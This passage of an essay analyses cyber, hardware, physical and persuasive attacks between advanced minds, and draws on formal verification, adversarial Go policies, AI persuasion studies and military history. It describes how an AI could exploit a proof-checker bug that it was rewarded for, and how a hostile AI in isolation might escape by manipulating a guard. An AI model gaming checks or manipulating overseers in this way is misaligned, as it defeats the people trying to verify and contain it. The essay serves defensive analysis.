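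On the helicopter, seL4 separated two partitions of the mission computer. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that one held all the security-critical code, including the code that communicated with the flight computer and the ground station. The other ran the camera software on Linux, an ordinary operating system, which everyone expected to have flaws.

DARPA gave the hackers, who had all the code and documentation, six weeks to break into the helicopter's software. After they failed to get in from outside, DARPA gave them full control of the camera partition, and they still couldn't get out of it. The team repeated the attack in flight with test pilots aboard, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

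This was a demanding test, because the attackers started inside the machine and knew how it worked. But six weeks of human effort can't show what a superintelligence would find. DARPA describes the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, which is a stronger claim than the engineers made. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the link between the separate proofs and the security of the whole system remained informal. Attackers in the camera partition could also send false data to the rest of the mission computer, so the software receiving that data had to check it.

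### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem seems to threaten the approach, because it implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is secure. The same is true of any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever leak a secret. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without access to the secret, then leaks the secret if P finishes. Running the checker on the new program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

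The theorem is only a limited obstacle, because the defender needs just one program that does the job and that it can prove safe, not a way to judge every possible program. It can discard any program for which it can't find a safety proof, even if many of those programs are safe. It can also write in a restricted language in which every loop has a fixed limit, so that every program is certain to finish. The seL4 proofs show that such a proof can be found for at least one useful program.

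Rice's theorem matters more when a mind wants to run software that its opponent wrote. No general method can determine whether that software is safe, but the defender can demand a proof of safety along with the program, an approach called proof-carrying code. This favours the defender, because the opponent has to find the proof, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

### What a specification can omit

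A program can meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification leaves something out. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a photo-cropping tool that Google released with Android phones in 2018. In 2023 researchers found that the part cropped out stayed in the file, so anyone who had cropped a credit card out of a photograph might still have shared the image of the card. The tool displayed the cropped picture correctly, but nobody had required it to delete the rest.

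seL4 met a similar problem. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from small differences in timing. Böhme treats this as a violation of seL4's guarantee of secrecy. Strictly speaking, no theorem turned out to be false, because the proof had excluded timing, but a user whose secrets had leaked would find little comfort in that.

Attackers can also exploit the assumptions behind a proof. Böhme cites a study of two processor designs with security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how to attack the designs by breaking each one. In another case, researchers found that the proof of a C compiler, a program that turns C into machine code, relied on a false assumption. As a result, a compiled program could give a wrong result.

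Source code does not always determine what a program does. The C language leaves the effect of some operations undefined, and a compiler may then do anything. For example, a programmer might add a check for a number that has grown too large, and the compiler might delete the check but keep the error it was meant to catch. A proof about the C code alone would not cover this, so the seL4 team later verified the machine code too.

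Böhme concludes from these and other difficulties that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a large system unhackable, but it doesn't mean that an attacker will always find a way in. Böhme recommends using each successful attack to improve both the software and the method that missed the flaw. This process might eventually leave no flaws to find in a kernel whose job never changes, but it probably never will in a program that gains new features every month.

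### Whether the flaws run out

A defender that can't prove a program correct might try to find and repair every flaw. The earlier example of a program with 20 flaws assumed that repairs add no new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) accepts that any fixed system has finitely many flaws, but points out that real systems keep changing and that even security fixes can introduce new flaws.

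If each repair adds r new flaws on average, a program with N flaws needs about N/(1 − r) repairs in total. A program with 20 flaws needs about 22 repairs if one repair in ten adds a flaw, and 40 if one in two does. If each repair adds more than one flaw on average, the number of flaws tends to grow as people repair the program.

Some evidence suggests that thorough searching uses up the flaws in a program. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and has fixed them all. The same model scanned 178,000 lines of curl, a widely used data transfer program that people and AI tools had already reviewed heavily. Daniel Stenberg, curl's main developer, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the scan found one vulnerability. The comparison is rough because Firefox is much bigger, but the difference is what one would expect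 if earlier searches had left little to find in curl.

However, a search may find nothing only because it used the wrong method. Many developers rely on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme mentions Suricata, a network-security program that was fuzzed for years before a person reading the code found a one-line error that could crash it.

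zlib, a compression library, had also been through extensive fuzzing by the time GPT-5.5-Cyber tested it. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the model wrote new tests for a dozen of the library's entry points. The most successful one found bugs that appear only when the operating system temporarily stops accepting data, a situation that feeding in random files would not create.

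### How far AI has reduced the work of proof

Proving software correct avoids the problem of choosing the right tests, but its cost has limited it to small systems. Heiser (2026) still describes the breadth and depth of the seL4 microkernel's verification as unrivalled, but that verification covers only about 10,000 lines of code. At an older estimate of $200 to $400 a line for critical software, proving ten million lines would cost $2 billion to $4 billion.

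AI has started to change this. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and proved that the translation works. The main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns exactly the original.

A blogger then spent a weekend trying to break the new version with an AI agent. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that more than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent found two bugs elsewhere. According to the conclusion quoted by jmason.ie (2026), one was a "missing specification" that let an attacker stop the program from working, and the other was in the software that runs every Lean program.

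The theorem shows how such an omission can happen, because it covers only data that the program compressed itself. An attacker can send the decompressor a file that no correctly working compressor would produce. A specification meant to hold against a hostile mind would have to cover those files first.

Verified software is also in commercial use. Amazon's cloud business uses SampCert (Lean, 2026), which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can recover personal data from them. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof. A proof doesn't have to make software slower, since for one common type of noise SampCert runs more than twice as fast as a widely used alternative.

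The largest proof so far is a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in 2026. It is 65 times as long as the original seL4 proof. At the seL4 project's rate of about 8,000 lines per person-year, people would have taken more than 1,600 person-years to write it. Lines in different proof languages aren't equivalent, and proving a theorem isn't the same as specifying a program, but the labour of writing proofs no longer looks like a lasting barrier.

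Soon afterwards, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean itself. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a very short, invalid proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

An honest engineer is unlikely to trigger, by accident, a bug that makes a proof checker accept a bogus proof. The bug is much more dangerous when the proof comes from an opponent, or from an AI whose training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted by any means. A defender can reduce the danger by running every proof through several checkers that share no code, because a bogus proof would then have to get past all of them.

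A superintelligent mind could presumably do all this work. Suppose the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the program, which is a more pessimistic assumption than a constant ratio of 27 lines of proof per line of code, the seL4 team's figure. A program of ten million lines would then need about 360 billion lines of proof. A mind that wrote a million lines a second would finish in about four days.

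### The balance today

Few people today run formally verified software, and attackers are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. AI completed it in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. If every step were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent, so a small gain in reliability can double the chance of finishing a long attack. With only ten runs each month, chance could also explain much of the difference. The designers had to leave a way through the network, so the test measures attacking skill but not whether well-built software can be broken into. AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

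Defenders can use the same models, but they are finding flaws much faster than they can fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, developers had yet to patch more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found. The next table shows where 281 open-source projects stood on 22 May, as reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

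| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Those that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 |
| Reviewed cases that were real | 1,726 |
| Reports that developers received | 1,596 |
| Reports that developers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Fixes that developers made | 97 |

If the unreviewed cases are as reliable as the reviewed ones, about 20,900 of the 23,019 are real, and developers had fixed fewer than one in 200. The reviewers may have started with the most convincing cases, so the true number could be lower.

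A fix also has to reach the people who need it. For 17 years, a flaw in the core of the FreeBSD operating system let attackers run their own code on a machine remotely. FreeBSD's developers patched it in March 2026, after the AI model Mythos Preview found it. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* argues that the model only recalled the flaw from its training data, which included another project's 2007 fix to the same code. That would make the discovery less impressive and the failure to patch more serious, since a fix existed before FreeBSD adopted the code.

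Murphy and Stone are most worried about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software and spend little on security. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many of these firms have been safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in labour and has a 5 per cent chance of yielding $100,000. The expected return is $5,000, which is less than the attack costs. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack becomes profitable although the firm's defences haven't changed.

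The security writer Bruce Schneier expects the danger from software flaws to rise before it falls. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, May 2026), he writes that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and that many systems will never be patched. In the long run, though, he expects AI to write much more secure software and give defenders the advantage.

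He is less certain in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, written a month earlier. He calls code without any vulnerabilities "an impossible goal", but thinks very good tools could make software "essentially vulnerability-free". Much depends on how well AI learns to write secure code, how quickly it can produce reliable fixes, and how many subtle flaws remain once the obvious ones are gone. He also doubts that anyone will ever fully stop attackers from manipulating defensive AI systems.

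It seems reasonable to expect the short-term danger from exploitable flaws to shrink, because it comes mostly from old software and from fixes that haven't been installed. Old software eventually goes out of use, and developers can automate the installation of fixes. But this could take decades, and companies may keep adding new flawed software in the meantime.

### Two minds that write all their own software

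Two technologically mature minds would have none of these old systems unless they chose to keep them. Each could write its own software from scratch, prove the important parts correct and update every machine it owned without waiting for a customer's permission. One argument for defence that Lohn collected is that defenders determine the digital terrain. A mature mind could do this completely, whereas a human company does it only partly because it buys most of its software from others.

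A defender would also know its own programs better than the attacker would. If it first had copies of itself attack each program, the real attacker would be no cleverer than those copies and would probably have to work without the code.

Inherited tools could undermine even careful source code. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts a flaw into the programs it translates. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds its hidden instructions to the new compiler, so the trick survives without appearing in the source. Two minds that grew out of human software might inherit the same corrupted compiler. If only one of them knew about it, the other's careful source code would not protect it. A cautious mind would therefore verify its machine code directly, as the seL4 researchers did, and repeat the check on computers that had never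 run the old tools.

The mind itself is the hardest program to specify. An engineer can prove that a kernel never writes outside its memory, but nobody knows how to write "never draws a harmful conclusion from a message" as a formal condition. If the mind is a neural network, proving that the code runs the network correctly doesn't show that the network will respond sensibly to everything it reads.

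Limiting access partly solves the problem. The defender could have a separate copy of itself read the opponent's messages in a sealed partition and send out only one of four answers, such as accept, refuse, ask again or end the talks. An attacker that took complete control of the copy could then only choose among four outcomes that the defender had made safe in advance. However, the defender would learn very little from each message. A mind that wanted to study its opponent's science would need a wider channel, which would carry more risk.

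More spending would help an attacker less in software than in physical conflict. The attacker cannot break in at any level of spending if the defender's theorems include every property that matters and its machines satisfy the theorems' assumptions. If the defender has overlooked a property, the attacker may need to spend almost nothing once it has thought of that property. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the defender has overlooked something exploitable. Then the attacker's chance of breaking in by sending data is at most 1 per cent, however much it spends, so the defender has an absolute advantage over any opponent that needs better odds.

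## Attacks that avoid the software: hardware, physical force and persuasion

An attacker who can't break a program can still attack the things it depends on. The program needs a chip that carries out its instructions correctly, and it stops running if someone bombs the building that houses the chip. If the program is a mind, it also has to draw sensible conclusions from what it sees and reads. A proof that software meets its specification, such as the one for the seL4 microkernel, doesn't cover any of these dependencies.

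### Faults in memory

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to refresh it many times a second. The Rowhammer attack works because the memory cells sit so close together. If a program reads one row of cells often enough between refreshes, the neighbouring rows lose charge faster than usual and some of their bits flip. The program never writes to those rows, and may not have permission to. A proof that one program can't change another's data assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it, so even a correct proof may not hold on a real machine.

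Manufacturers responded with memory chips that detect rows being read unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Attackers got past this by also reading many decoy rows, which overloads the chip's record of frequently read rows. Many computers also have error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each block of data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three may go unnoticed.

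*GPUHammer* (2025) produced the first such faults in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. It flipped eight bits on one processor model and none on two others, and the manufacturer, NVIDIA, recommended error correction as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped up to 377,000 bits per gigabyte with error correction switched off. With it switched on, one processor model had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each of these errors disabled the processor until someone reset it. The paper also showed that an ordinary user could still gain privileges reserved for the system's owner.

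Those attackers could run their own programs on the chip, which a distant opponent normally can't do. But *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes earlier attacks that flipped bits through a network card. They worked only if the receiving computer handled incoming data in particular ways. A message can therefore cause a hardware fault even when the software has no flaw, though a careful defender can make this much harder.

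### Signals that a computer leaks

Hardware can also reveal secrets even when it works correctly. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one, in at most 208 guesses (26 × 8) instead of up to 209 billion (26⁸).

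In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that small differences in timing could reveal the secret keys of several widely used encryption systems. A few years later, he and his colleagues recovered keys by measuring how much power a chip drew.

Engineers can prevent timing leaks by making a program take the same time whatever the secret is. They can also make power measurements much harder to interpret by splitting each secret into random pieces and processing the pieces separately.

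Distance also helps the defender, because an opponent light-years away can't attach a probe to the chip and can only observe when replies arrive and what they contain. If the defender sends exactly one reply an hour, and every calculation finishes within the hour, the opponent learns nothing from their timing.

### Tampering before the chip arrives

Most companies that design chips pay another company to make them. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who changes the design after it leaves the designer. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small circuits that each perform one simple operation. In all four generations of manufacturing technology they examined, they found cells that look the same in electron microscope images but do different, usually opposite, things. They swapped such cells in the design of a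 small processor to create a hidden way for an ordinary program to gain extra privileges.

Inspecting chips this closely usually destroys them, so a buyer can check only a sample. If an attacker has swapped one chip in 1,000 and the buyer inspects 100 at random, the chance of finding a swapped chip is about 10 per cent. A change to the design files would affect every chip, so inspecting a single chip would expose it, provided the change was visible.

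Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with very little effect on size or speed. However, Dorschel and colleagues considered only swaps between existing cells. They say that no practical defence exists against an entirely hostile factory that can change anything.

### Whether a mind could build hardware it can trust

A technologically mature mind could avoid hostile suppliers by making its own chips in its own factories. But older machines would have built those factories and might have passed on corruption, as a corrupted compiler does in Thompson's attack. The mind could reduce this risk by making the same chip in factories with separate histories and checking that the chips always give the same results.

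Better error correction would help against memory faults. Suppose an attack flips each bit in a block independently, with a chance of one in 10,000. If the block has 128 bits of data and the usual 8 extra bits, three or more flips occur about once in 2.4 million attempts. A code that could repair ten flips would need roughly 80 extra bits, and the chance of eleven or more flips would be about 6 in 10²⁷. An attacker would try to concentrate the flips in one block, so the real chance would be higher, but the defender would still be much safer for less than twice the memory.

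The defender needs this design only for the computers that handle data from outside. If those are one part in a million of its computers, making them 1,000 times as bulky adds only 0.1 per cent to the total bulk.

Even so, a proof can only cover a model of the chip, and engineers have to measure the real chip to test whether it matches. Against a distant opponent that can only send data, the defender's advantage could become absolute in practice, though never strictly so. That advantage disappears if the opponent gets close enough to use radiation, a laser or a drill.

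### Force against the machine

Drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 without needing a software flaw. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), they hit two buildings in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. The strikes also cut power to the buildings, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Amazon expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections fully.

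Six months later, Amazon could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News (*Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Markovic reported that customers had permanently lost data (*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

A mind with nearly perfect software could still be destroyed by a physical attack. Suppose it has a 99.9999 per cent chance of withstanding a software attack and a 60 per cent chance of withstanding a physical one. Its chance of surviving both is just under 60 per cent. Making the software perfect would add less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Moving the computers somewhere safer, and so raising the chance of withstanding a physical attack to 70 per cent, would add about ten percentage points.

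This weakens the two-part argument considerably. An absolute advantage in software protects a mind only while its machines are intact, and whether they stay intact depends on the balance between offence and defence in physical space.

Good software still limits what an attacker can gain by force. If a mind encrypts its archives with a 256-bit key, it can make them all unreadable by erasing the key. The attacker then captures working hardware but cannot read the archives. This only works if the mind notices the attack in time, and an attacker who seizes a running computer may still find the key in its memory.

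Losing a working copy of the mind itself would be worse. The attacker could restart the copy thousands of times, try a different message on it each time, and then send any successful ones to the copies that were still free.

### Weapons that run on software

Physical defence also depends on secure software, because an opponent that could take over a mind's sensors and interceptors would not have to defeat them physically. Buterin's argument that engineered germs are survivable therefore depends on secure software too.

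Software attacks probably threaten physical defenders more than physical attackers. An attacker can launch a projectile with no radio receiver, or even a rock with no computer. A defence has to combine reports from many sensors and send orders to many interceptors, which gives an opponent far more places to send false data. Strong software defence keeps this network working and so shifts the physical balance towards the defender, but only partly, because the defender can still run out of interceptors.

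If the 30 billion outposts in the screen discussed earlier all ran the same program, one flaw might let an attacker switch off the entire screen. If the defender used ten unrelated programs and mixed the outposts evenly, the same flaw would disable only a tenth of them.

### Backups

A mind with complete copies elsewhere can survive the loss of a site. A second building a few kilometres away protects data from a fire, but not from an enemy who is bombing the whole area. A more distant copy is safer but more out of date. A copy a light-year away is always at least a year behind, and a mind that had to restart from it would lose everything it had learned in that time.

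The link that updates a backup can also carry an attack to it. Suppose an opponent secretly corrupts a mind, and the mind discovers this after 30 days. Every backup from those 30 days is suspect, so the mind needs an older one that nothing could have altered since. It could keep that copy in storage with no power and no connection, which would also make it hard to find. But a stored copy can't run until it is loaded onto a computer, so the mind also has to hide computers and the machines to start them.

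### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

An attacker has to reach a machine to use force against it, but can mislead the mind running on it by putting something where that mind will look. Nobody can fully specify what a learned mind should believe, so even one that performs very well on average may have rare blind spots that an attacker can search for.

The board game Go is a good test because programs have played it better than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker practised on a frozen copy of KataGo and could find out how it would respond to any position. It learned to win more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best humans, using about 14 per cent of the computing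 power used to train KataGo.

The attacker played poorly enough for amateurs to beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

KataGo lost less often when it had more time to think. But it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour even on a very good home computer. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from records of the games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

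KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they had an attacker and a defender take turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

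| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the trick, up to December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the trick, up to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
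| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network | A ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the 4 per cent result shows. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. The defenders still lost because the attacker trained last. One defended version never lost to the original attacker, but after more training that attacker beat it in 92 per cent of games. The extra training took 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance seems to favour attackers.

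These results show that a program can be far better than any human and still have a blind spot that a weak player can exploit, but not that one superintelligent mind could do this to another. KataGo couldn't learn during a match or work out why it kept losing in the same way, and its attackers could practise on a copy of it. The original attacker won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had never practised on. An opponent with no copy of the mind to practise on would be closer to that position, although people later used the same trick to beat several other programs.

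It is unclear whether greater ability closes such gaps. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models on tasks such as recognising spam. When a defender used more computing power to train a model against attacks, the attacker could keep its success rate steady with a proportionally smaller increase. If the attacker's computing power grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender that used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. But larger models were harder to attack after this training, and if the trend continues, a large enough model would take more computing power to attack than to defend. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

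### AI against expert persuaders

An attacker could also try to persuade people through argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes.

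Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. Coaching the debaters, partly by letting them practise against the AI, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to similar speeds and lengths. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims seemed to work about equally well.

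The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

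This is strong evidence that AI can out-argue people in text, but every listener was human. The AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, which leaves a person about 23 seconds to read and judge each one. A mind of equal ability could check the claims as fast as its opponent could produce them. It would also know that it was talking to an enemy, while these listeners had little reason to be suspicious. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume, which would not favour either side in a contest between equals.

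### Filtering messages, or refusing them

A unified mind that checks its own reasoning might be much harder to mislead than a Go program or a person. It could show each message to several isolated copies of itself and act only if they agreed. Identical copies would share blind spots, so training them differently would work better. The original Go attacker's poor results against unfamiliar programs suggest that this would help.

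A little direct evidence suggests that filtering can work. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) describes a puzzle in which attackers try to trick a language model into revealing a password. An AI wrote new defences, and the researchers rejected any that stopped the model answering innocent questions. Within ten attempts, none of the attackers they tested could extract the password, and defence appeared simpler than attack. But these attackers had developed their methods against earlier defences. The Go programs also did well against old attacks, and lost only when someone trained a new attacker.

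Careful reasoning helps less when an opponent can fake the evidence. Suppose a mind thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a fleet is approaching. A real fleet always produces a heat signal, which also occurs by chance 5 per cent of the time. If the signal appears, the mind should raise its estimate to 69 per cent. But if it knows that its opponent fakes the signal half the time when there is no fleet, it should raise its estimate to only 17 per cent. The mind has reasoned perfectly and hasn't been fooled, but its sensor has become much less useful, and it may now ignore a real fleet.

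Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, considered how humans should treat a message from aliens. People could examine a simple picture or plain text on paper, but a complex message might need a computer and could contain a hostile AI. They imagine running it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. They argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will get out eventually, so the only choices are to destroy the message or accept the risk.

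That argument depends on running the AI indefinitely. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent a year, it reaches 63 per cent over a century, but a reader who stops running the AI after one year faces only a 1 per cent chance. Most of the escapes that Hippke and Learned describe also rely on people, such as a guard whose daughter is dying of a disease that the AI offers to cure, and a unified mind would have no such guard to bribe.

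The mind could refuse to read anything its opponent sends. This would also make it harder to blackmail, since a threat can't influence a mind that never receives it. But the mind would miss any benefit from reading the messages. Hippke and Learned themselves strongly recommend reading an alien message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

If two minds refused to read each other's messages, the main drawback would be that they couldn't make a deal. In the earlier example, they contest resources worth 100, and each expects 40 from war. An even split would give each 50, but they have to communicate to agree on it. Suppose reading the opponent's messages leads to that split unless a message subverts the reader, which then loses everything. Reading is better than war if the chance of subversion is below 20 per cent, because 80 per cent of 50 is 40. If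 a sealed copy reads the messages and can pass on only a few safe answers, the chance should be well below that.

No mind can refuse all input, because it has to watch the sky for projectiles. Its opponent can choose some of what it sees there. A simple program that calculates only positions and speeds would be easier to verify than a learned mind, but it could still follow a decoy.

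## What the history of war says about offence and defence

Writers who disagree about the offence-defence balance all appeal to the history of war. Some point to inventions, such as the siege gun and the machine gun, that gave attackers or defenders a large advantage. Others reply that each advantage faded, and that war kills about the same share of people as it did centuries ago.

### Castles, siege guns and angled fortresses

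In the late Middle Ages, a small garrison in a stone castle could hold off a large army for months. The castle's high walls were hard to climb but easy to hit, and by about 1450 guns could knock them down. A French army with siege guns retook Normandy from the English in about a year, in 1449 and 1450, and many garrisons surrendered once the guns were in position. In 1495 the French took Monte San Giovanni, an Italian castle that had reportedly once survived a seven-year siege, in eight hours.

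Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls backed by earth, which absorbed the shot. They also added bastions, angled platforms jutting out so that guns on each could fire along the wall beside it. Attackers at the foot of the wall no longer had anywhere to shelter. These fortresses were spreading by the 1530s, and sieges became slow again. A Spanish army took three years to capture Ostend, from 1601 to 1604. Building the new walls could also ruin a city. Siena began in 1553, ran out of money and surrendered in 1555.

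Siege guns favoured attackers for about 80 years, and angled fortresses then favoured defenders for about 140. Attackers recovered mainly through better methods. At Maastricht in 1673, the French engineer Vauban dug trenches parallel to the walls and connected them with zigzag trenches, so his men stayed under cover as they approached. The city surrendered in less than two weeks.

In the 1790s border fortresses were as strong as before, but revolutionary France raised armies so large that they could march past them and leave only a small part of their troops behind for sieges. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera describes this change in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), one of the main tests of the theory. He adds that French soldiers were loyal enough to look for food without deserting, so they depended less on supply lines.

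### Trenches and tanks

By 1914 armies had grown large enough to cover an entire frontier. Van Evera points out that size then helps the defender, because the attacker can't go round the defending army. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a crowded front shows the same pattern.

Machine guns, trenches and barbed wire stopped attacking infantry, and railways brought up the defender's reserves faster than the attacker could advance on foot. The attacker couldn't use the same railways, because retreating defenders tore up the track. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army lost more than 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing. After four and a half months it had advanced about 10 kilometres.

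Europe's generals had expected attack to win. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army, saying the war would be settled before reservists could join it, three or four weeks after it began. All the great powers adopted offensive plans, and Van Evera argues that this mistake helped cause the war. Russia and France hurried to mobilise because they thought whoever moved second would lose.

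The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in 1986 that the generals look more foolish in hindsight than they were. He argued that Germany's plan came close to succeeding, and that France could not have helped its ally Russia without being able to attack Germany.

The defenders' advantage on the Western Front lasted about three and a half years. In March 1918, after a short surprise bombardment, German infantry advanced up to 65 kilometres in two weeks by sending small groups past the strongest positions. They had hardly any tanks. In 1940 Germany combined tanks, aircraft and radio, and defeated France in six weeks, although the French and British together had more tanks.

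Defenders learned to stop tank attacks in about three years. At Kursk in July 1943, Soviet troops had months of warning and laid many belts of mines and anti-tank guns. The German attack advanced about 35 kilometres at its deepest point before it stopped.

### Bombers and nuclear weapons

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". British planners estimated in 1937 that German bombing could kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. One reason is that radar, which British engineers first tested in 1935, let fighters meet the bombers instead of searching the sky for them.

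Some bombers always did get through, as Baldwin said they would, but the defenders only had to shoot down enough of them to make the attacker stop the raids. If an air force loses 5 per cent of its bombers on each raid, a crew has a 21 per cent chance of surviving 30 raids (0.95³⁰), and the attacker soon runs short of trained crews. In October 1943 the United States lost 60 of 291 bombers in one raid on the German town of Schweinfurt. It then stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escorts until it had enough long-range fighters, early in 1944.

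Shooting down 5 per cent of the bombers is useless when they carry nuclear weapons. Even if the defender shot down half of 100 bombers, the other 50 could destroy 50 cities. Van Evera nevertheless says that nuclear weapons gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but like Jervis he means that defenders can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, not that they can stop the weapons from arriving. Attackers have had the advantage in destroying cities for about 80 years, and missile defence has not removed it.

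### Ukraine

Taking ground has again become hard in the war in Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced only 15 to 70 metres a day. The fastest, towards the city of Pokrovsk, covered about 50 kilometres in nearly two years, which is about the same speed as the British advance on the Somme.

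Drones are a large part of the reason. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. President Zelensky said drones were responsible for more than 80 per cent of the targets Ukraine destroyed in 2025, though he is not a neutral source. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can find and hit a vehicle several kilometres behind the front. Both sides suffer from this, but the attacker suffers more because it has to gather its forces and leave cover.

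The front sometimes moved faster. In September 2022 Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres near Kharkiv in about two weeks, after finding a thinly defended stretch of the Russian line.

Drones have also made some kinds of attack easier. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Outside estimates were lower, but the operation still destroyed bombers that cost far more than the drones. The same war therefore favours defence in holding ground but attack in destroying expensive machines that sit in the open.

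### Whether technology, skill or belief matters most

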